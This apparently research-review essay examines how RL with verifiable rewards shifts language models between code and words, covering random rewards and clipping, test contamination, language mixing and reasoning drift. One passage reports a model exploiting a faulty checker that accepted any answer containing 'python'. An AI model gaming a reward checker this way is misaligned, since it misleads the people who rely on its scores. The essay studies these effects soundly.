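On AIME problems, however, the reasoning models averaged 71.8% and the ordinary models with an interpreter averaged 48.8%. This is the strongest result here in favour of words, and it comes from the task most like the ones on which Qwen models stopped reasoning in code. The two Qwen3 models were nearly level, though, with 75.3% for the reasoning model and 74.1% for the ordinary one. The reasoning models also had far more training, so the gap doesn't show that words are a better notation for mathematics.

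### Why an interpreter could reverse the shift

Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B both moved towards words in the earlier studies and towards code in the studies with an interpreter. Their move to words therefore can't come from a fixed preference for English, or from reinforcement learning always favouring it. The simplest explanation is that in each case the models moved towards the medium that gave more correct answers. An interpreter makes correct programs much more likely to earn the reward, while a model that has to guess what its program would output loses many of those rewards.

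The evidence for this is indirect, because the studies with an interpreter also changed the prompts and the training questions. Isolating the interpreter's effect would require repeating ToRL with the same prompt and questions, but with the model making up its programs' output instead of running them, and comparing how many answers contain code in each run.

The lack of an interpreter also can't explain every switch from code to words. The 1-billion-parameter models in Zhao and colleagues' study switched even though the grader ran their programs, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 kept reasoning in words when it had an interpreter available. Both running the code and earlier training in either form can change which form is more accurate for a model.

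## Is the change of style caused by the reward or by the training algorithm?

Over 300 training steps, a reward assigned by coin toss raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for a reward for correct answers. The coin-toss reward also made the model write more code. A model's style can therefore change even when the reward carries no information about which style works better, so the training algorithm or the model itself must determine the direction of the change. On mathematics problems, however, the move from code to words has appeared only with rewards that depend on the model's final answer.

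### Why a coin toss should teach nothing

Rewarding answers by coin toss does not favour correct ones, even though most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers become correct during training. GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group. If 8 of 16 answers get heads, those 8 have an advantage of +1 and the other 8 have an advantage of −1. A correct answer is as likely to be penalised as rewarded, and the expected advantage of every answer is zero.

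Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, that if the rewards are independent of the answers, changing the definition of a correct answer in any way would not affect the distribution of possible training runs.

The probability of the random reward makes little difference to the size of the gain either. Shao and colleagues found gains of 15 to 20 points with a 70%, 50%, 30% or even 0.1% chance of a reward, though the gains came at different speeds. At 0.1%, only about one group in 63 contains a reward. The model didn't change when the chance of a reward was zero.

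### How clipping works

GRPO and PPO reuse each batch of answers for several updates, and clipping limits how far those updates can go. In Shao and colleagues' set-up, it works like this:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 64 questions, and the software records the probability of every token.
2. The algorithm divides the 1,024 answers into eight parts and makes one update from each.
3. After the first update, the model is no longer the one that wrote the answers. For each token, the algorithm computes the ratio $\rho$ of its current probability to its recorded probability.
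4. The algorithm stops raising a token from a good answer once $\rho$ exceeds $1+\epsilon$, and stops lowering a token from a bad answer once $\rho$ falls below $1-\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ is 0.2.

For a token in an answer with advantage $\hat A$, the algorithm maximises

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

With coin-toss rewards, pushes up and down cancel on average as long as $\rho$ stays between the limits. When $\rho$ is outside the limits, only the pushes that move it back toward them remain.

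Shao and colleagues illustrate the resulting bias with two tokens. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which it can never reach, so clipping never limits its increase. A token with a probability of 0.02 has an upper limit of 0.024, which it reaches after an increase of only 0.004.

The rarer token also has a lower limit of 0.016, below which clipping helps it to recover, but Shao and colleagues' argument depends mainly on the upper limit. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for the lopsided distributions typical of pretrained language models, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it concentrates it on a few. In the paper's experiments with random rewards,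 entropy fell in models from several families, so the upper limit seems to have had the stronger effect.

The two-style model shows how a small bias can remain. Suppose a single token decides the style, and the model chose code 65% of the time when it wrote the batch. After a few random updates, the share of code is equally likely to be 73% or 57%. The ratio for code is still within the limits in both cases, but the ratio for words is not:

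| Current share of code | Ratio for words | Pushes that remain | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.27/0.35 = 0.77 | Towards words | 0.10 towards words |
| 57% | 0.43/0.35 = 1.23 | Towards code | 0.12 towards code |

The strength of each push is $p(1-p)/2$, where the factor of 1/2 arises because only half of the coin tosses push in the remaining direction. The push towards code is slightly stronger, even though every answer has an expected advantage of zero. If the model had started with 65% words, the push towards words would be stronger by the same calculation.

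### Training without clipping

Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by removing clipping in three ways. They deleted it from the algorithm, made each update use the whole batch, or made the batch small enough for a single update. The last two methods keep the ratio at 1, so clipping never takes effect.

With clipping, random rewards steadily raised both the share of code and the average probability of the tokens in the model's answers. Without clipping, the share of code didn't rise steadily over 650 steps, and accuracy didn't improve reliably.

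When the researchers repeated the runs with different random seeds, the results of deleting the clipping term varied widely, and some runs reached high accuracy. The other two methods gave stable results but made only an eighth as many updates, so the model had less opportunity to change. Deleting the clipping term is therefore the fairest comparison, even though its results vary the most.

In an online research note, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four algorithms on the same model. With RLOO and REBEL, which stay closer to the true gradient of the average reward than PPO and GRPO do, accuracy stayed flat under random rewards and rose only with rewards for correct answers. With PPO and GRPO, random rewards could change accuracy considerably. Under GRPO, they raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another.

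In another test, with two options that had the same average reward, GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE did not. This bias is separate from winner-take-all learning, which happens only when some answers get more reward than others.

In the first version of their paper, Shao and colleagues called the role of clipping a conjecture and left the exact mechanism to future work. In the ICML 2026 version, they present clipping as their explanation. The evidence is better for clipping's effect on style than for its effect on accuracy, since amplifying a common habit improves accuracy only if the habit is a good one.

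### Had the model seen the test?

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the gains instead to the model having already seen many of the test questions and their solutions. They gave models the beginning of each question and checked whether the models could reproduce the rest exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rest of question from first 60% | Llama 3.1-8B, rest of question from first 60% |
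|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions after seeing only the first 60% of each question, compared with 2.4% for the Llama model. This is hard to explain unless test questions were in the training data, a problem known as contamination. Qwen's low scores on tests published after its release also support this explanation.

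Shao and colleagues' own results fit this pattern. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, but the gains from such rewards mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

To test the model on questions it couldn't have seen, Wu, Zhang and colleagues built RandomCalculation, a generator of arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. They trained on 700 expressions of a given length and tested on another 300. Exact answers often had many decimals, so a reward of 1 or 0 would almost never have been 1. They therefore gave partial credit for an answer $a$ close to the correct value $b$:

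$$r=1-0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1)-0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct value is 200, an answer of 200.5 earns about 0.75 and an answer of 210 earns about 0.48.

With this reward, the model improved steadily on both 5-step and 10-step expressions. Its average reward exceeded what the original model achieved by taking the best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on 5-step expressions, which faded on 10-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones made performance collapse.

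They think random rewards make the model recall answers it has already learned, through a combination of contamination and clipping. A memorised answer consists of high-probability tokens, which clipping favours. Tokens in a 10-step calculation often have probabilities near 0.5, where clipping has little net effect.

Random rewards may also have improved scores by making up for a poor prompt format. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much higher on MATH-500 without the chat template, the standard markers around a question and answer. Training with random rewards brought the model roughly up to that score. Chandak and colleagues similarly argue that an improvement in reasoning should at least beat what better prompting can achieve without training.

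### Memorised answers and the change of style

Wu, Zhang and colleagues explicitly reject the idea that random rewards help by bringing out code. They cite the model's answers to MATH-500 questions, which stayed fairly similar after random-reward training. The word overlap between answers from before and after training was 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 on 5-step arithmetic.

But an average overlap of 0.60 still allows many answers to change form. In Shao and colleagues' run with random rewards, 142 of the 500 questions had moved from words to code by step 150. Correct answers to those questions rose from 34 to 98, which accounts for 64 of the 78 extra correct answers on the whole test. On questions the model answered in code both times, it lost 9 correct answers.

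The model may have memorised solutions that contain code, so its use of code doesn't rule out memorisation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues themselves found valid Python in its answers to incomplete questions. But Shao and colleagues found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, so it wasn't only repeating memorised answers.

RandomCalculation can't separate these possibilities. A program for one of its expressions would only restate the expression, leaving the model to do all the arithmetic itself, so even if random rewards had led to more code, the extra code wouldn't have helped much.

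*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for signs of memorisation inside the model and attributes the gains to particular layers. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A model could also improve on a question for other reasons, so this criterion assumes much of what the study needs to show.

### Is the clipping bias too small?

Chen, Li and colleagues argued in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (December 2025) that clipping is too rare to explain the gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and settings close to those of Shao and colleagues. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. From these figures they calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

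The clipping correction could still matter despite its smaller size, because with random rewards the unclipped part of the update has no consistent direction. Suppose each update combines a random push of strength 17 with a steady push of strength 1. After $n$ updates, the random pushes add up to about $17\sqrt{n}$ and the steady ones to $n$, so the steady ones catch up after 17² = 289 updates, or about 36 training steps at eight updates per step. This example favors clipping, since the ratio is at least 17 and the corrections won't all point the same way, but it shows how a small bias can matter over hundreds of steps.

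Their training runs are stronger evidence. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. This contradicts the claim that random rewards need clipping to improve accuracy, although both teams found large differences between runs.

The two teams agree more about concentration. Chen and colleagues found that entropy fell steadily with clipping and could rise without it. They take this as evidence that clipping makes the model more predictable without making it better. A more predictable model could easily settle on its usual style, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did with code.

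They also prove that random updates can have a similar effect without clipping. In a simplified choice between two options, entropy falls on average if the more likely option has a probability below about 82%. A model that chooses code 65% of the time is within this range, so chance alone could make it settle on one style, and in some runs that style might be words. This could partly explain why Shao and colleagues' runs without clipping varied so much.

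As an alternative explanation, Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If $n_c$ of $G$ answers are correct, the expected loss compared with a perfect checker is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}$$

For 16 answers, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 3 if 12 are correct. But this loss equals all the encouragement that a perfect checker would have given the correct answers, so on average they receive no net encouragement. The formula helps explain why stronger models train more steadily, but not why they improve.

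Chen and colleagues also found gains in a Llama model that had learned to reason from the outputs of a stronger model. Without clipping, its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score fell sharply. Qwen models therefore aren't the only ones that can improve this way, but contamination could still have contributed, because both the original Llama model and the stronger one showed signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

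### Random rewards as a test of the starting model

In a study dated September 2026, Mao and colleagues argue that both explanations overlook the model being trained. They used OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. One copy came from the end of general pretraining, and another from shortly after the start of a second stage, which used more high-quality and task-focused text.

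The researchers trained both copies on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, and ran each combination 16 times. The test used newly generated arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K.

| Copy that wrote the answers | Copy in training | Score before | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
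| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later copy gained more even though the answers and rewards were identical. This is evidence against Chen and colleagues' explanation that the number of correct answers in the batch determines how much a model can benefit.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised a later copy's score from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Random updates evidently help only if the prompt leads the model to produce something useful for training to strengthen.

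Because the test problems were new, memorised answers can't explain all the gains from random rewards, but these gains are unreliable. In ordinary reinforcement learning on the later copy, random rewards raised the score by an average of 26.8 points, and four of the eight runs produced most of that gain. Across twelve copies from the second stage, the average result ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to this 26.8-point gain.

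Shao and colleagues found that the finished OLMo2-7B wrote no code on MATH-500. If these copies also write no code on simpler problems, random rewards can improve a model without changing its style. Their effects on accuracy and style may therefore need separate explanations.

### What this means for the move from code to words

Comparing the correct-answer reward with the coin toss shows which observations need an informative reward:

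| Observation | With correct-answer reward | With coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B first writes more code | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B then writes less code than before training | Yes | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B gives up most of its code on mathematics | Yes | No |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves on MATH-500 | Yes | In some runs |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves reliably on RandomCalculation | Yes | No |

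The later fall in code is better evidence about the role of accuracy than the early rise, because a bias towards common outputs can't easily produce it. This is especially clear for Qwen2.5-7B, which began with code in about nine out of ten answers. Clipping should have favoured code, so the reward had to overcome that bias. Once words become more common than code, clipping would favour words and could speed up the disappearance of code.

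However, a model can learn something from a reward other than which answers are correct. Qwen2.5-7B also dropped most of its code when it was rewarded for particular wrong answers. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these answers were close to the right one, and that the model still had to produce an answer the checker could read. Reasoning in words might have been rewarded more often partly because it more often led to a readable answer.

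A faulty checker can also favour a style directly. *Checking the Checkers* describes an arithmetic experiment in which the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its true accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. The same survey reports that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500. If a checker's most common mistake is failing to recognise that a decimal equals a fraction, it could penalise code, whose output is often a decimal.

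None of these runs shows whether the shift from code to words depends on clipping, because PPO, GRPO and DAPO all use it. Training Qwen2.5-7B using RLOO without clipping, with a reward for correct answers, and counting how often it uses code would test this. If the reward is the main cause, the model should still shift to words.

### What evidence from Qwen can support

The experiments on Qwen models show that training on correct answers can move a model from code to words, but they do not show how common this is. The Qwen2.5 models come from one developer and share much of their training data, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models. OLMo2-7B-SFT and the small models that Zhao and colleagues built from scratch provide some independent support, though some of those small models moved towards code.

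Contamination makes Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 a poor measure of how well the model reasons in either style, but the counts of code still accurately describe what the model wrote. Memorised test questions can't fully explain the switch from code to words, because the Qwen2.5-Math models also made it on Minerva, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost none of the questions from memory.

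## Does reasoning stay in ordinary language as training goes on?

Several models trained on correct answers began to mix languages, switched from the language of the question to English, or used words in odd ways, though most of their reasoning is still readable. If reinforcement learning moved Qwen models from code to words because words are the best medium for reasoning, further training should instead leave models writing clear prose. The evidence better fits a simpler rule, that training strengthens whichever available form earns more reward.

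### Mixing English and Chinese

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to pretraining on several languages, mainly those two. In *MiMo* (2025), Xiaomi's researchers report the same mixing when they applied reinforcement learning to their own 7-billion-parameter base model.

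Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, looked for the stage of training that causes models to mix languages. They gave models the MATH-500 questions in Chinese and counted the answers that switched languages at least once, ignoring formulas.

| Model | Latest kind of training | Answers with a switch | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
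| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Example answers and human preferences | 8.8% | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2% | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Example answers and human preferences | 8.4% | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR, with a reward for using one language | 27.1% | 0.38% |

When the questions were in English, none of these models switched language in more than 0.6% of answers.

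In both families, the models trained with RLVR mixed languages more often than the ones tuned on examples and preferences. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed them only slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3, and less often than DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek had trained not to mix. Li and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate was low because they always took the model's most probable token. They call their conclusion about RLVR's role preliminary because the models also differ in other ways.

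The better evidence comes from checkpoints of a single model saved during GRPO training. This 1.5-billion-parameter model had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It mixed languages in 25% of its answers at the start of GRPO training, 73% after 800 steps and 100% after 1,800. Through step 800, mixed answers scored higher than single-language answers, so the two-style model predicts the increase.

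At step 1,200, answers in one language scored higher than mixed ones (0.611 against 0.555), yet mixing still became the norm. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 64 answers, only nine of them in one language, so the reversal could easily be chance. If it was real, mixing may have spread because it was already more common, since on-policy sampling favours the more likely of two correct answers.

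### Does mixing help?

To test whether mixing languages improves reasoning, Li and colleagues blocked English tokens while QwQ-32B-Preview answered Chinese questions. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 questions. But on 118 fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance examination, the model did better when it could use only Chinese. Blocking tokens may itself hurt performance, because it forces the model to write text it would normally avoid.

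A finer test changed one position at a time. The researchers blocked a language switch that the model was about to make, or forced one where a switch was possible but not certain, and compared the final answers with and without it. Across 11,986 positions in MATH-500, the switch made no difference at 80%, helped at 10.5% and hurt at 9.2%. Mixing languages therefore seems to be mostly harmless variation, with a small net benefit.

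Some switches between languages are clearly convenient. In one answer, the model writes the English word "undefined" in a Chinese sentence about division by zero. The English word takes one token, while the usual Chinese equivalents take two and are more ambiguous.

In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) examined 15 languages and found that models mixed languages more on harder questions and in scientific subjects. They classified each line by language, which is difficult when a line is mostly symbols, so the figures for mathematics may be too high.

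They also had three models solve logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars while restricted to reasoning in particular scripts. On Hindi questions, reasoning in Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115% in relative terms. Latin or Chinese script also helped on Arabic and Japanese questions, while the models did best on English, French and Chinese questions when they reasoned in the question's own script. Allowing both Latin and Chinese scripts was no better than allowing only one. The gain for Hindi therefore appears to come from reasoning in a language the model handles well, not from mixing languages.

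### From Ukrainian to English

The closest parallel to the move from code to words appears in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025). Its researchers translated GSM8K into five languages and used GRPO to train models to answer correctly, without rewarding any particular language. These are the results for two models and two of the languages:

| Model | Language of the questions | Words in that language, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
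|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Ukrainian | 82.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 70.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Thai | 94.2% → 84.1% | 58.3% → 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Ukrainian | 98.8% → 99.3% | 34.8% → 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Thai | 87.2% → 8.3% | 36.6% → 68.3% |

The Llama model switched from Ukrainian to English but mostly kept reasoning in Thai, while the Qwen model did the opposite. Properties of the languages themselves can't explain why the models differed, so the cause must lie in the models, including what they learned in pretraining. The Llama model also improved almost as much in Thai as it did by switching from Ukrainian to English, so a model can improve a lot without changing language.

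Harder questions can trigger the switch. After 2,000 steps on the Korean version of GSM8K, the Qwen model still wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean. When the researchers added harder problems, this fell to 14.5%. They attribute the drop to Qwen solving the hard problems more often in English, which is similar to the explanation that follows from the two-style model.

### Rewarding the use of one language

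To stop DeepSeek-R1 from mixing languages, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

Suppose a chain of thought entirely in the target language is correct with probability $a_1$, while a mixed one is correct with probability $a_2$ and has a share $s$ of its words in the target language. If correctness and consistency have equal weight, the expected rewards are $a_1+1$ and $a_2+s$. Mixing pays only if

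$$a_2-a_1>1-s$$

A complete switch to another language makes $s$ zero, so it can never increase the total reward. But a chain with 0.4% foreign words loses only 0.004, which even a tiny improvement in accuracy can outweigh. This may be why DeepSeek-R1 still switched language in 27.1% of its answers to Chinese questions, though only 0.38% of its tokens were not Chinese.

DeepSeek reports that the consistency reward slightly reduced performance. In its comparison, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding got a little worse. In the Ukrainian run, a consistency reward kept the Llama model writing in Ukrainian but reduced the gain in accuracy. *Think Natively* (2025) reports that without the consistency reward, its model was more accurate but answered every question in English.

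Keeping a model's reasoning in the intended language doesn't always lower accuracy, though. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a small model that completely stopped using the intended language when it was rewarded only for accuracy. Adding a reward for language consistency brought the language back without making the model less accurate.

Such rewards are also hard to design. Xiaomi's researchers could easily detect Chinese characters in an English answer, but English words in a Chinese answer were harder to judge because they also appear in formulas and code. Their penalty didn't fully stop the mixing, and it created an incentive to answer everything in English.

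### Odd words and clipped phrases

Other models keep to English but use it strangely. OpenAI's o3 wrote "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in one chain of thought, and in some tests it used the word "overshadow" tens of thousands of times as often as it appears in ordinary web text. GPT-5's reasoning in an evaluation by the research organisation METR included the phrases "But forging above" and "Ear illusions".

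Copies of o3 from before its safety training used unusual terms but had much less repetition, so the repetition probably came from the later training rather than from rewarding correct answers.

According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, tests by the AI safety organization Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in the English sentences around them, and they were more common when the model was stuck in a loop.

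*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, October 2026) reports a controlled comparison of small Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models trained on GSM8K, either with RLVR or by imitating worked solutions. Sullivan and Koller cut each chain of thought at ten points and asked three other small models to guess its final answer from the part before the cut, without seeing the question. If the guesses match that answer, the reasoning is easy to follow.

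The reasoning of the Llama and Gemma models was harder to follow after RLVR than after imitation, but there was almost no difference for Qwen. The gap for Llama and Gemma remained when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. They suggest that RLVR changes a model's language when the model has to learn something new. Before training, Qwen's first answer was correct 41% of the time, compared with 6% for Llama and 2% for Gemma, so Qwen could improve largely by learning to stop after its first answer.

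This is plausible, but three models are too few to rule out other differences between them as the cause. The comparison is also with models that had just imitated clear solutions, so it doesn't show how far RLVR moved the language from where it started.

The changes were mild. In a problem where one person has 2 fewer jewels than another, who has 25, the Llama model writes "2 − 25 = 23" and gives the correct answer, 23. In another problem, it calls the $100 price of grooming a dog "the cost of the dog". Both chains of thought are still in ordinary English, but the model misuses a symbol in the first and a phrase in the second. A reward based only on the final answer does nothing to correct these errors.

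### Does training compress the text?

Clipped phrasing could be a form of compression. Long chains of thought take time and money, so developers sometimes penalise length, and a model then gets a higher reward if it fits more information into each token. DeepSeek used such a penalty for its V3.2 model, whose reasoning on long puzzles drops verbs and spaces and abbreviates names.

However, the abbreviations don't reliably save tokens. In a puzzle about animals, the model shortened "Dog" to "Dg", although "Dog" takes one token and "Dg" takes two. One passage took 92 tokens with the abbreviations and would have taken 89 with the full words. The model seems to be imitating the way people write quick notes, whether or not this saves tokens. Its occasional Chinese supports this, since it sometimes contains a wrong character pronounced the same as the right one, a common mistake when people type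 Chinese phonetically.

A small informal experiment tested the idea using entropy:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of a text's tokens that are token $i$, so entropy measures the variety of the finished text, not of the model's predictions. Higher entropy leaves room for more information per token, so it should rise if reinforcement learning compresses reasoning. But chains of thought from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters had about 0.7 bits less entropy per token after reinforcement learning than those from a version without it.

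This is only weak evidence against compression. The formula ignores the order of the tokens, so it gives an upper limit on the information in a text. A text that endlessly alternates between two words scores 1 bit per word, even though every word after the first two is predictable. The limit can therefore fall even if the trained model's text holds no less information. Training might also remove decorative vocabulary first, which lowers entropy, and only later compress what remains. Testing that would require measurements throughout a training run.

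### Why most reasoning is still readable

Most chains of thought from models with public weights are readable, if terse, so the strangest examples are not typical. Even QwQ-32B-Preview, which switched languages in most of its answers to Chinese questions, wrote about 96% of its tokens in Chinese.

One explanation, which Sullivan and Koller discuss, is a principle called RL's Razor. It holds that among the ways to solve a task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the base model. On-policy training can reinforce only what a model already writes, and most of what a base model writes resembles its pretraining text. This explains why reasoning stays familiar to the model, but not why it should be in words, since code was just as familiar to the Qwen2.5-Math models and they stopped using it during training.

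Developers also work to keep reasoning readable. DeepSeek trained R1 on thousands of examples of clear, conversational reasoning before its main reinforcement learning, so the readability of R1's reasoning is weak evidence about what rewarding correct answers alone would produce.

Sullivan and Koller prove that RLVR can take a model arbitrarily far from human language, while training by imitation keeps it within a finite distance. They also prove that limiting this distance limits the reward a model can get, and conclude that models must drift further from human language to keep improving.

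That conclusion depends on how they define drift:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P^{\mathrm{HL}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$P^{\mathrm{HL}}$ is the distribution of what people would write, including their final answers as well as their reasoning. Suppose a model words its reasoning exactly as people do, but its answers are right 99% of the time, while people's are right 90% of the time. Its drift is about 0.14. At 99.9999% accuracy the drift is about 1.06, and if the model never makes a mistake the drift is infinite, even though the wording of its reasoning hasn't changed. The proof therefore shows that a model has to differ from people to be right more often than they are, but the difference can be entirely in its answers.

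## What does the language of thought hypothesis claim?

The language of thought hypothesis holds that people think in an inner language, often called Mentalese, whose sentences are built from symbols by rules of grammar, and that thinking consists of operations on those sentences. Mentalese is supposed to be neither English nor Python. The hypothesis is about the format of thinking and makes no direct claim about which of these a thinker will write, whereas language drift is a change in what a model writes.

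William of Ockham gave the first systematic account of a mental language around 1323. The idea had little influence from the sixteenth century until the philosopher Jerry Fodor revived it in *The Language of Thought* (1975). Fodor added the claim that the mind processes its inner sentences much as a digital computer processes symbols.

### One inference, four claims

*The Language of Thought Hypothesis* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates several claims that Fodor combined. Four of them are enough to describe how a simple inference is supposed to work: all whales are mammals, this is a whale, so this is a mammal.

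**There are inner representations.** To believe that all whales are mammals is to have something in your head, presumably a brain state, that means that all whales are mammals. It counts as a belief because of what it does, such as serving as a premise or guiding action. When you infer a conclusion from two premises, your representations of the premises cause your representation of the conclusion.

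The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that a system can act on a belief that it doesn't represent anywhere. For example, a programmer once remarked that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although this wasn't written anywhere in the program. Fodor answered that a system must represent what it works on, such as positions on the board, but can follow a rule without representing the rule. In the same way, someone can draw the conclusion about the whale without ever thinking about logic.

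**The representations have parts combined by grammar.** If $W$ means "is a whale", $M$ means "is a mammal" and $a$ stands for this animal, the inference is

$$\forall x\,(Wx\rightarrow Mx),\quad Wa\quad\Longrightarrow\quad Ma$$

The first premise means that anything that is a whale is a mammal. $W$ appears in both premises and connects them. If each belief were a single switch with no parts, the switch for "all whales are mammals" would share nothing with the switch for "this is a whale". Fodor meant "parts" literally. On his view, whenever a whole inner sentence is present in the mind, so are its words.

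**Meaning depends on the parts and the structure.** $W$ means the same thing in both premises. Swapping $W$ and $M$ in the first premise keeps the same parts but changes the meaning to "all mammals are whales", and the conclusion no longer follows.

**Thinking operates on form.** A mechanism could detect any two sentences of the forms $\forall x\,(Fx\rightarrow Gx)$ and $Fn$, and produce $Gn$. It would need no information about whales, and it would work equally well for parrots and birds. The rule never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, so a physical process that responds only to the shapes of symbols can reason correctly. For Fodor, this explained how a brain could be rational. Critics worry that, on this view, a thought's meaning has no effect on what happens next, and some argue that mental computation responds to meaning as well as form.

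*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) illustrates the fourth claim with two machines that get from "A and B" to "A". The first writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The second is a network in which activity at a node labelled "A and B" activates a node labelled "A". The labels are only for the human reader, and the network would run the same way without them. It would also need a separate connection to get from "C and D" to "C", whereas the first machine's rule already covers this case.

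Someone can accept some of the four claims and reject others. In his commentary *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, Chalmers accepts that thoughts have sentence-like structure but rejects the claim that cognition works by computing over their symbols.

### Fodor's argument from psychology

Fodor originally argued that psychology already relied on an inner language. In his view, the only remotely plausible theories of perception, decision-making and language comprehension described these processes as computations. Computation needs a medium for representing things, and Fodor took that medium to be language-like. He therefore concluded that psychologists were provisionally committed to the hypothesis.

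This argument became weaker in the 1980s with the rise of connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units. Each unit becomes more or less active depending on the units connected to it, and learning changes the strengths of the connections. Such a network computes without storing sentences or applying rules to them, so computation alone doesn't imply an inner language.

Today's language models are networks of this general kind. Chalmers argues that the success of deep learning is strong evidence that symbolic algorithms cannot duplicate what these networks do. That undermines the claim that only symbol processing could produce intelligent behaviour, but it doesn't show that human minds lack symbols.

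### Thoughts without limit

Fodor and Pylyshyn also argue from productivity, the ability to think an unlimited number of different thoughts. Twenty names and ten verbs give 4,000 sentences of the form "John loves Mary". If "Ann believes that" can go in front of any sentence, including one that already begins that way, the number of sentences is unlimited. A finite brain can't store each of these thoughts separately, but it can build them from a finite stock of symbols.

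One objection is that nobody ever thinks infinitely many thoughts. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland denied that unlimited capacity is essential to human thinking, and pointed out how badly people understand sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved." Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed this difficulty to limited memory. People easily understand other sentences with many nested clauses, such as the nursery rhyme about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat, and they can understand harder ones with more time or a pencil and paper.

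They also say that giving a symbolic computer more memory doesn't require changing its program, while adding units to a network changes the network itself. This contrast is less sharp for a language model, which can write intermediate results into its own input without changing its parameters.

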